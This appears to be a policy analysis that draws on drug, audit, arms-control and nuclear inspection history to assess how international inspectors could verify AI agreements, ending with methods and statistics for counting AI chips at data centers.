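The trial is also small enough that it could miss a substantial effect. Suppose that 13% of announced visits end in the most serious classification, the rate for all FDA drug inspections in fiscal 2019. With 250 visits in each group, the FDA would have about an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 22 or 23% at the usual 5% significance level. If surprise raised the rate by 60%, to about 21%, the trial would miss the effect more than a third of the time.

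By May 2024, the FDA had begun 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 preannounced ones. Of these, 28 were in China, where travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work. An internal evaluation of the first phase in India, completed in April 2023, reported that investigators had twice found another country's regulator already at the factory. One factory had gone out of business, and another, already under an import alert, told investigators it was not ready for inspection. In the latter two cases, the FDA sent the investigators to a different factory the next day. GAO's account of the evaluation does not give finding rates for unannounced and preannounced inspections, and the FDA did not expect to complete the final evaluation for several years.

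In May 2025, the FDA announced that it was extending unannounced visits beyond the pilot. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the share of the India office's inspections that were unannounced rose from 47% in fiscal 2025 to 87% in part of fiscal 2026. The China office's share rose from 19% to 61%.

In India, the share of unannounced inspections rose mostly because the office made fewer announced ones. It made 139 inspections in fiscal 2025, about 65 of them unannounced, and 76 in the part of fiscal 2026 that Miller and Zeta cover, about 66 of them unannounced. The drop in announced inspections would be somewhat smaller over the full year. In China, the number of unannounced inspections rose from about 36 to about 70, even though the second period was shorter.

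Miller and Zeta call unannounced visits "a more effective tool for assessing true manufacturing quality" but give no figures for what inspectors found on them. They may be right, since a factory is likely to look different when it hasn't had time to prepare. But if nearly all visits become unannounced, the FDA will have fewer announced ones to compare them with, making the size of the effect harder to measure.

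A factory needs days or weeks to clean a production line and rewrite its procedures, so five days' notice is much better than 12 weeks. At a data center, someone could delete a file in minutes. To catch that, an inspector would have to arrive with almost no warning, or the operator would have to keep records it can't change.

### Interpreters and time

Even an unannounced inspection doesn't help if the investigator can't understand what people are saying. The FDA generally does not bring interpreters on foreign inspections, so the factory supplies one, who may be an employee or a hired consultant. Eleven of the 18 investigators GAO interviewed were unsure whether what they heard through these interpreters was accurate. One went to a Chinese factory that had promised English-speaking staff, found none, and had to conduct interviews with an app on a phone. Another said that hired consultants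 sometimes seemed to be coaching the company during the inspection.

An office in the country can help with translation. For unannounced for-cause inspections in China, investigators took along Chinese staff from the FDA's office there and trusted their translation. An FDA official said there were not enough of these staff for every inspection. An American investigator who flew in for the week would still benefit, because the help comes from local employees.

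The FDA designed a trial of 34 to 119 inspections in mainland China to compare its own interpreters with those supplied by factories. The trial had not begun by July 2025, when the FDA told GAO that it lacked the resources, according to GAO's updates on the recommendations in *Drug Safety* (2022). A trial with about 34 inspections could probably detect only a very large difference.

Residents also have more time. Members of the foreign cadre travel for three weeks at a stretch and make two or three inspections back to back, sometimes in different countries. If an inspector finds something odd late in a visit, staying longer cuts into the next inspection. Eight of the 12 cadre members said they had little flexibility to extend a visit. A resident usually has one inspection scheduled at a time and can more easily go back the next day.

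This is a plausible advantage of living nearby, and it might matter more for AI than for drugs. Checking a usage log against other evidence is slow, and the first discrepancy will often have an innocent explanation that someone has to check. A regulator could give visiting inspectors the same freedom by scheduling fewer inspections per trip, but it would then do fewer inspections overall.

The FDA also draws on people who know the country by accepting inspection reports from European regulators under mutual recognition agreements. Since 2020 it has also recognized inspections they make in places like India and China. By contrast, Arnold & Porter's *Root Causes Updates And Insights On Quality And Inspections* (2026) notes that a remote review of a factory's records under the FDA's statutory powers does not satisfy the agency's inspection requirements. So the FDA requires a visit, but the inspector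 doesn't always have to be American. A similar arrangement for AI would need a partner that already inspects AI companies competently, and there is no obvious candidate yet.

### American audit inspectors in China

The PCAOB's experience in China is a better test of access than of residence, since for years its inspectors couldn't get in at all.

An audit firm checks a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on whether they are reliable. PCAOB inspectors then check the audit firm by choosing some of its audits, reading the working papers, and asking the staff what they did and why. Any firm, including a foreign one, that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and accept inspection. China refused to allow full inspections, citing its sovereignty and laws on state secrets.

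Congress responded in December 2020 with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. The act required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban US trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect the company's auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later shortened the period to two years. About 200 Chinese companies were at risk of a ban, including some of the country's largest technology firms.

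In August 2022, China signed an agreement that let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers, and interview everyone involved. More than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen from mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. In December, the PCAOB announced it had obtained complete access, which removed the immediate threat to the companies' listings. It can reverse that finding if China obstructs it again.

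The inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC. A serious deficiency means that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion when they gave it, not that the company's accounts were false.

Eight audits is a small sample. If the four KPMG audits had been chosen at random, finding deficiencies in all four would be compatible with a true deficiency rate anywhere from 40% to 100%, at the 95% confidence level. But chance alone does not explain the combined result very well. Across all firms, the PCAOB found deficiencies this serious in about 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022. If the true rate at the two Chinese firms had also been 40%, and the eight audits had been independent random draws, the chance of finding seven or more deficient audits would have been less than 1%.

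The PCAOB tends to select audits where it expects trouble, so these were not a random sample. It does this in other countries too, so selection doesn't by itself explain the gap, but the inspectors may have chosen especially risky audits for such an important first visit. The audits were also not independent, since each firm used the same methods and training on all four of its audits, and one bad procedure could have caused problems in several.

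Most importantly, these were first inspections. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the results unacceptable but said that such rates were not unexpected when inspectors enter a country for the first time. Compared with other firms in their first inspections, Chinese auditors may therefore not be unusually bad. Poor early results from AI inspections would likewise be weak evidence that the host country was cheating.

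The inspectors flew in and the firms knew they were coming, but the inspectors could still find a lot because auditing rules require a firm to complete its file on each audit within weeks of signing its opinion. After that, the firm may add material if it records who added it, when and why, but it may not remove anything. An honest firm's file would therefore look much the same whether inspectors arrived tomorrow or in three months.

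Dishonest firms can use advance notice of an inspection to alter their records. In 2016, the PCAOB fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million, partly because its staff had altered working papers before an inspection and partners had then lied to investigators. Records that a company must preserve therefore reduce the need for surprise inspections only if inspectors can tell when someone has changed them. The same would apply to a developer's training transcript.

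### Did access improve the audits?

The inspection results don't show whether auditors do better work when the PCAOB can visit them. To find out, researchers need a quality measure for every audit, including those no inspector has seen.

In a 2016 study in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics*, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with similar companies whose auditors were in countries that kept them out. At the time, China and several European countries kept them out. He looked at how often auditors warned that a company might not survive, how often companies reported serious weaknesses in their financial controls, and how much they appeared to manipulate their earnings.

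Audits looked better where the PCAOB had access. Auditors gave more warnings, companies reported more weaknesses, and there were fewer signs of manipulated earnings. Lamoreaux found no such differences before the inspections began, which makes it less likely that countries that let in foreign inspectors simply had better auditors all along.

I find this the most convincing evidence that foreign inspection changes behavior. It largely avoids the problem of *v × d*, because the outcomes come from company filings instead of inspectors' findings. But governments chose whether to admit the PCAOB, so this was not a randomized experiment, and something else could have changed in those countries at about the same time. The measures are also indirect, since an auditor who expects an inspection might issue more warnings to protect herself even when the company is fine.

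A 2017 study by Simon Fung, K. K. Raman and Xindong Zhu also found improvements in foreign audit firms' work for clients not listed in the United States, whose audits the PCAOB has no authority to inspect. Inspections could have this effect by changing how a firm trains its staff and reviews their work. An AI company might likewise improve its testing of all its models after inspectors examine one, but it could also keep a careful team for the work inspectors see and a less careful one for everything else.

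Both studies measure the effect of access, because the PCAOB's inspectors mostly travel to the firms they inspect. The studies don't show that stationing inspectors abroad would have improved the audits further.

### Leverage and its limits

The PCAOB gained access to inspect in China because the threat of delisting applied to about 200 companies at once, and only the Chinese government could remove it. An import alert normally penalizes one factory, whose government may not care much. The American rule on blocked end-use checks combines the two approaches, since it penalizes individual companies for what their government does. For AI, threatening a whole country's supply of chips would probably gain inspectors more access than threatening one data center, but it would also do more harm if the host government refused anyway and the threat had to be carried out.

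A regulator has less leverage when its own country needs the product. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the FDA had banned imports from foreign factories where its investigators found faults, but had exempted more than 150 drugs or ingredients from those bans since 2013, largely to prevent shortages. A government that depended on AI services running in a foreign data center could face the same choice between enforcement and supply after a bad inspection.

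Companies can also avoid inspection by delisting. On August 12, 2022, two weeks before China signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would delist from New York, citing the cost of keeping the listings and low trading volumes there. Delisting would put their future audits outside the PCAOB's reach, and companies with the most to hide may be the most likely to leave.

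## What have arms control inspectors abroad detected and missed?

Drug factories and audit firms admit American inspectors because they want American customers or investors. In arms control, the inspected party is usually a government, which admits inspectors because it has signed a treaty and often because it can inspect the other side in return. These inspectors have done well at places they could watch continuously but badly at places nobody had told them about. Governments have been reluctant to use their strongest right to visit such places.

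### Watching the gate of a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It took effect on June 1, 1988, and let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one factory in the other's country. A month later, American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city near the Urals, and Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah. Under this arrangement, called portal monitoring, they could watch the gates day and night and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, which comes from an official history.

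Votkinsk was the harder place to monitor. The plant had assembled three missiles that the treaty banned, the SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23. It was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The SS-20 and SS-25 had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. Inspectors had to tell them apart through the wall of a closed canister by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 meters on an SS-20 and 3.07 meters on an SS-25.

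Inspectors first measured each railcar to see whether it could hold a banned missile. If it could, they pulled it through an X-ray machine called CargoScan. According to the Federation of American Scientists, CargoScan measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Eight times a year, inspectors could also choose a missile at random and have its canister opened.

The value of these random checks depended on how many missiles the Soviet Union might disguise. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year (an invented figure) and ten of them were disguised SS-20s. Inspectors checking eight canisters at random would have about a 67% chance of finding at least one SS-20. If only one missile was disguised, the chance would be 10%. That low chance was tolerable because one extra SS-20 would hardly have changed the military balance, but one forbidden AI training run could matter much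 more.

The Soviet inspectors at Magna had simpler work. The plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. It covered 185 acres, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. But any vehicle large enough to carry the missile's first stage had to leave by a single road. The inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check these vehicles for cargo longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters. The two governments later reduced the length limit to 3.25 meters.

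#### The dispute over the X-ray machine

The United States considered CargoScan essential, but American inspectors worked at Votkinsk for more than a year and a half without it. When the machine was ready in early 1990, Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and the way it stored data.

On March 1, a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and Soviet officials would not let the inspectors X-ray it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building inside the American compound, under constant watch, while their governments discussed the problem. On March 9, Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. The inspectors had the missile's canister opened and looked inside, but two more railcars left the same day without being X-rayed.

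The inspectors could see that the Soviet Union was denying them a treaty right, but they couldn't stop the train. The US secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, which the Los Angeles Times (1990) described as probably the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and scanning began by the end of March. A team that only visited the site might have learned about the missing scans much later. But the inspectors still relied on the two governments to resolve the dispute, and both governments wanted to keep the treaty and were negotiating others.

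#### What the gate inspectors achieved

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure of the inspection systems under the INF Treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons. Those systems detected the few known serious violations. This record would not include undiscovered violations, however, and the Soviet Union may never have tried to smuggle out an SS-20 missile. The record is therefore better evidence that portal monitoring removed an easy way to cheat than that it would have caught every attempt.

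Satellites also helped the gate inspectors. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that six times in one year, at American request, Soviet crews wheeled out all the SS-25s at their bases and left them exposed for 12 hours so that the United States could photograph them from space. To go undetected, an SS-20 would have had to get past the inspectors at Votkinsk and then stay out of sight at a base.

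INF monitoring ended at both plants when the inspection rights expired on May 31, 2001. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which did not allow X-rays. They instead recorded a unique identifier on each missile, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet by DTRA, the US defense agency that ran the monitoring.

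The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) explains that the dispute concerned a cruise missile. INF inspections had ended 18 years earlier, so the dispute doesn't show that portal monitoring failed. But inspectors at Votkinsk could never have caught a banned missile that Russia built and shipped elsewhere.

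### Accounting for nuclear material

Inspectors at a missile plant only had to recognize large objects leaving it, but IAEA inspectors have to follow uranium and plutonium through plants that turn them from gas into powder or metal. They use material accountancy, which works much like checking a warehouse's stock.

The operator of a nuclear plant first gives the agency an itemized list of its material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, explains that the list records the type, quantity, form and exact location of the material, as well as any changes since the last report. Inspectors then measure some of it themselves and work out whether anything is missing:

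missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of uranium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 104 kg, the 1 kg difference might be due to theft or measurement error. If the total measurement error is typically half a kilogram, a plant with no theft would appear to be missing 1 kg or more about 2% of the time.

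Measurement error becomes a serious problem at large plants. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1% could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten bombs' worth. The agency's seals reduce the problem, because inspectors don't have to measure a container's contents again if its seal is intact.

Krawec attributes much of the system's strength to comparing information from different sources. The agency compares its own measurements with what a state reports, and checks both against news reports, scientific papers, trade data and information from other governments. To hide a diversion, a state has to make all of these agree.

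Inspectors have caught a false declaration by taking samples. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the agency's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency demanded access to two more sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had not found out how much plutonium it had.

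### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Material accountancy can miss nuclear work in places where inspectors don't apply it. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research center near Baghdad, about twice a year and checked the fuel for its declared reactors. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were using large electromagnets and gas centrifuges to try to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of this work took place in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

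The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had little information about where to look, and accusing a member state was a serious political step. Baker notes that the older inspection system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though other countries' secret programs, like Iraq's, ended or came to light before they produced a weapon.

Iraq's plans also show the weakness of predictable visits. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to build a bomb from the reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting, hoping to extract the uranium between visits. An accurate count on the day of an inspection would not have prevented this, since the inspectors might not have returned in time.

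Inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear program after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave them access to any site in Iraq, and governments began sharing intelligence with them. In June 1991, inspectors followed a tip to a military site and photographed trucks carrying away equipment for the electromagnets used to enrich uranium, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Few countries will accept inspections on those terms unless they have just lost a war.

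#### Wider access under the Additional Protocol

The main peacetime response was the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997. Besides reporting its nuclear material, a state that accepts the protocol must declare related work, such as making centrifuge parts, and describe every building on a nuclear site.

Inspectors can then enter any of those buildings, sometimes with two hours' notice if they are already at the site. They can ask to visit other places to resolve questions about the state's reports. They can also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles, which may reveal enrichment long after the equipment has gone.

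These powers would have made Iraq's work at Tuwaitha much harder to hide. Someone would still have had to suspect a secret plant elsewhere before inspectors could find it, and Baker notes that the agency relies on national intelligence services to volunteer such tips. The protocol makes the tips politically easier to follow up, because the agency can ask for access without making a formal accusation.

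Baker found no known major failures where the Additional Protocol was in force. This record is encouraging, but it may partly reflect which countries chose to join, because the protocol is voluntary and a government with a secret weapons program has a strong reason to stay out.

### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from January 2016. It stopped on February 23, 2021, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Many of the agency's cameras stayed on at first under a temporary arrangement, but Iran kept the recordings.

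The agency's record soon began to deteriorate. In September 2021, its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that Iran had not answered requests for access to the monitoring equipment, according to the International Crisis Group. He said his confidence in the continuity of the record had fallen significantly. Iran had also removed the cameras at Karaj, a workshop that made centrifuge parts, after an attack there that June. In November, Grossi complained that Iran had broken a deal to restore access to the workshop, The Jerusalem Post reports.

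In June 2022, Iran removed 27 International Atomic Energy Agency cameras from sites around the country. By then, the agency could no longer say how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors could still count the machines at declared enrichment plants, but not any that Iran had assembled and stored elsewhere.

Yet until June 2025, the IAEA knew a lot about Iran's uranium, because its inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Just before the Israeli and American strikes that month, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this. The stockpile was enough for about ten bombs, though Iran would have had to enrich it further to make typical weapons-grade uranium.

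The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew all its inspectors from Iran by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and on July 2 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran ended the agreement in November. Further American and Israeli attacks in February 2026 again stopped the agency's work.

Satellite images have filled only part of the gap. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it couldn't tell what the vehicles were carrying. Iran has declared another enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, but the agency doesn't know its precise location. The agency had planned to visit the plant in June 2025 but canceled when the war began.

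#### The position in late 2026

The agency still could not account for the uranium in November 2026. In a report dated November 13, Grossi wrote that it had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier. The unaccounted-for material included the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use, which is not a finding that Iran had diverted any.

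IAEA inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council that month, for the first time in 20 years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran on November 19 to let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

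Iran has not agreed. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on November 29 that the IAEA could not demand inspections while the sites were under threat and the agency refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military action. Whether or not that is true, a country that expects an attack has a reason to keep inspectors away from its most important sites.

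Regaining access would not by itself fill the gap in the inspectors' records. Suppose inspectors returned and found and measured 400 kg of the highly enriched uranium. Iran might say that bombs had destroyed or buried the other 41 kg. Inspectors could search the rubble and check Iran's records, but they might never be sure that Iran hadn't moved the material to a secret site during the months when nobody was watching.

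### The challenge inspections nobody requests

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member government that suspects another of a violation request a challenge inspection anywhere in that member's territory. The host cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over what the inspectors see.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. Its Executive Council can cancel a request it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority of its 41 members. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so five days may pass between the warning and the first look inside. While they wait to enter, the inspectors can record vehicles leaving.

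Inspectors may still have limited access once inside. The host can cover sensitive equipment or let inspectors enter only some rooms, which the inspectors choose, to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Without this "managed access", many governments would probably not have accepted such intrusive visits.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention appears to have used its right to request a challenge inspection. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, described a request against Syria as unprecedented, and there is no public sign that any government has requested a challenge inspection since.

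Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and its declared stockpile was gone by the following year. Yet the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks in 2017 on Ltamenah, a town in the north. The article *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some of its sarin secret or started making it again. Inspectors could have been right about every declared weapon and still have missed the sarin used in these attacks.

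Russia's patronage of Syria may explain why no government asked for a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that governments tend not to request these inspections when the violator has a great power as its patron. Russia could not have blocked the inspection alone, since canceling it would have taken 31 votes, but it could more easily protect Syria from the consequences with its veto on the UN Security Council.

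Governments have other reasons to hesitate before requesting an inspection. A request may reveal how they learned about a site, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host used the five days to clean up, the visit could make a guilty government look innocent. The OPCW could also investigate Syria in less confrontational ways, including through a team that identified who was responsible for attacks.

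The right to request a challenge inspection might deter cheating even if nobody uses it, since a government can't be certain that its rivals never will. Syria's case suggests that this deterrent is weak when requesting an inspection carries high political risks. A challenge provision in an AI treaty would therefore be less useful than it looks if every request required one government to accuse a powerful rival.

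### What treaties have chosen

Under bilateral treaties, governments have usually done the inspecting themselves. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 in a 2026 analysis for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The inspectors came from the parties in 95% of cases in bilateral treaties. They came from an institution in 47.4% of cases in multilateral treaties, compared with 4.9% in bilateral ones.

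This difference has a practical reason. If 100 countries all had the right to inspect one another, there would be 4,950 pairs to manage. A shared inspectorate is easier to organize, and the researchers argue that its findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. They use this to argue for a new international inspectorate for AI.

They also found that institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by another party. Institutions may rely on these tools because they have many sites to cover, or because the tools suit nuclear material, so the comparison doesn't show that an international inspector would find remote monitoring more useful than a national inspector would at the same site.

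All ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with another country's satellites and similar means of monitoring are in bilateral treaties, as are all seven bans on concealment. Multilateral inspectors also need the intelligence that countries collect by these means, as the IAEA learned in Iraq, but the multilateral treaties in the data gave it no comparable protection.

These figures describe how governments designed treaties, not how often inspectors caught violations. The sample of 33 treaties is also small, especially since several mechanisms can come from the same treaty. A design may be common because it works or because it was the most the parties would accept.

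### The conditions that helped

The successful inspections had physical advantages that made a small team effective. An SS-20 was too large to carry out of Votkinsk unnoticed, and the plant had few exits that it could fit through. Thirty people could therefore check a large factory without knowing what was happening inside. They would have been much less useful if the banned product could have been sent out electronically.

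Nuclear inspectors rely on the fact that uranium and plutonium have mass and can't be copied, so if 10 kg leaves a store, that store has 10 kg less. They can't rely on size, because a bomb's worth of plutonium is small enough to carry. Counting would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because the original file would still be there.

Measurement also helps inspectors separate permitted uses from forbidden ones. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, which has no civilian use, with AI chips, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Uranium also has civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure its enrichment to tell power station fuel at 5% from bomb material at 90%. No equally simple measurement distinguishes a safe AI model from a dangerous one.

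An AI inspectorate could most easily try to reproduce the advantage of an unbroken record, at least for hardware. Chips can carry identifiers, and cameras can monitor the doors between inspectors' visits. Baker is fairly optimistic about such methods and argues that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear inspectors have managed. That preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing their users' secrets.

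Baker also points out that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, and the IAEA started with research reactors before it covered whole countries. An early AI inspection system could likewise be useful while it still had large gaps, provided governments knew about them and could close them quickly, whereas in Iraq it took a war to reveal how large the gaps in inspections were.

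## Can inspectors verify how many AI chips a site holds?

Nuclear inspectors' methods are better suited to counting AI chips than to anything else an AI inspector would have to check, because chips can't be copied. A small team could probably test the declared inventory of a large data center in a week or two. It would have much more trouble finding undeclared chips or proving what happened to chips that never arrived.

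Suppose the operator in country B declares 14,400 AI chips. They sit in 200 racks, the tall metal cabinets that hold servers, with 72 chips in each.

### From the list to the chip

The operator first sends the inspectors an inventory giving each chip's model, serial number and position in the building. The inspectors compare it with documents from other parties, such as the manufacturer's sales records and customs papers. If a serial number appears twice, or belongs to a chip that the manufacturer sold to someone else, they can ask about it before they travel.

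On site, inspectors walk through every room, including the storerooms and the loading bay. They then check the list against the racks in both directions, as auditors do in a warehouse. They pick entries from the list and look for those chips in the racks, which can reveal missing chips. They also pick chips in the racks and look for them on the list, which can reveal undeclared ones.

The inspectors should draw the random sample only once they are in the building. The operator may have known for weeks that they were coming, but this way it can't know in advance which of the 14,400 chips they will ask to see.

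At each chosen position, a technician slides out the server and an inspector reads the label. Labels are weak evidence because they can be copied from other servers. In late 2024, the US Commerce Department asked Nvidia how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked large server makers to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up* relays a report that some customers had copied serial numbers from Super Micro servers onto other machines. Some smugglers also changed the number displayed by the server's software.

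Five people involved in smuggling said they had got past Super Micro's recent inspections. Smugglers who failed were less likely to give interviews, so these accounts don't show how often the checks worked. They are still discouraging, and they are some of the only public evidence about physical checks on AI hardware.

A better test uses a secret key that the manufacturer puts inside the chip. The inspector supplies a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, offers a check of this kind for the company's two newest generations of chips, but not for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. For older chips, inspectors could run a timed calculation that a slower chip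 in a copied case would fail. They would cut the server off from the network during the test so that no other machine could supply the answer.

### How many chips to check

Call a chip irregular if it is missing, is a substitute, or is a different model from the one declared. If a share *f* of the listed chips is irregular, one random check misses the problem with probability 1 − *f*. The chance that *n* random checks find at least one irregular chip is

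1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the chips are irregular, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are irregular, the same chance requires 2,995 checks. If each check takes ten minutes, which is a guess, the work would take about 50 hours in the first case and 500 in the second.

These sample sizes hardly depend on the size of the site, which helps at very large ones. But 1% of a large site is a lot of chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, had acquired more than 136,000 Nvidia chips. If all of them were supposed to be at one site, an inspection of 299 chips could easily fail to reveal that a few hundred were gone. Larger diversions are easier to detect. If someone had resold a fifth of the chips, 14 checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding out.

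The formula assumes that inspectors draw each chip separately. They might prefer to check whole racks, which would require less walking and fewer shutdowns. Suppose the irregular 1% of the 14,400 chips fill two of the 200 racks. Five racks contain 360 chips, more than the 299 required, but the chance of picking at least one of the two irregular racks is only about 5%. Inspectors who drew 299 chips separately would have to visit about 155 racks.

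It also assumes that the test recognizes every irregular chip. If the test catches only half of them, inspectors need 598 checks instead of 299. If a substitute chip always passes the test, inspectors won't find it no matter how many checks they make.

The list must also be complete. The 95% figure applies only to chips that could have been drawn in the sample, so 2,000 undeclared chips behind a locked door would not change the calculation. Checking the chips in the racks against the list can reveal undeclared chips only in rooms the inspectors enter.

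Finding an irregular chip doesn't prove cheating either, because technicians sometimes replace broken parts and forget to update the records. If honest mistakes affected 0.5% of the entries, 299 checks would turn up at least one about 78% of the time. An agreement would need to say how many errors it tolerates and how long the operator has to explain them. Otherwise, most honest sites with that error rate would fail.

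### What power and cooling can add

Chips need electricity, so inspectors can compare the inventory with the site's power use. This works fairly well at a site where all the chips are the same kind and running hard. Most sites mix equipment, so the same power reading could come from many different inventories.

A site that draws 12 megawatts might use 2 for cooling and 1 to 4 for ordinary servers and storage, leaving 6 to 9 for AI chips. If an old chip uses 0.7 kilowatts and a new one uses 1.4, the site could be running from about 4,300 new chips to 12,900 old ones. These figures are invented, but a threefold range is plausible. Idle chips widen the range because they use much less power, and chips still in boxes use none.

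Power measurements are more useful for detecting equipment missing from the declared list than for detecting the removal of declared chips. If all the declared equipment at full load could use only 9 megawatts and the site draws 12, the operator has to explain the other 3. But removing 144 chips from the site in country B would cut its power use by only about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily variation.

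Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so inspectors can also estimate its power use from the cooling system. This helps if someone has tampered with the electricity meter, but it can't distinguish old chips from new ones.

Wasil and colleagues judge that coarse energy measurements may detect only large violations, and note that an operator could hide consumption by building inside a power plant. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable now for coarse detection, but reports that no published study gives the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power data. Power readings can give a visiting inspector good reason to ask about another room, but they are a poor substitute for counting the chips.

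### Keeping the count until the next visit

An accurate count starts going out of date when the inspectors leave. To keep it current, they could seal server cases and unused chips, point cameras at the doors, and record everything that enters or leaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose counting chips and installing cameras mainly to make sure that declared chips stay in their data centers. They think governments could do this immediately if they had access.

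Checking for missiles at a factory gate worked because the missiles were large, and the newest AI hardware is large too. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. At least one still turned up in Shanghai. A guard would notice a rack leaving a site, but could miss a few chips in a van carrying equipment out for repair.

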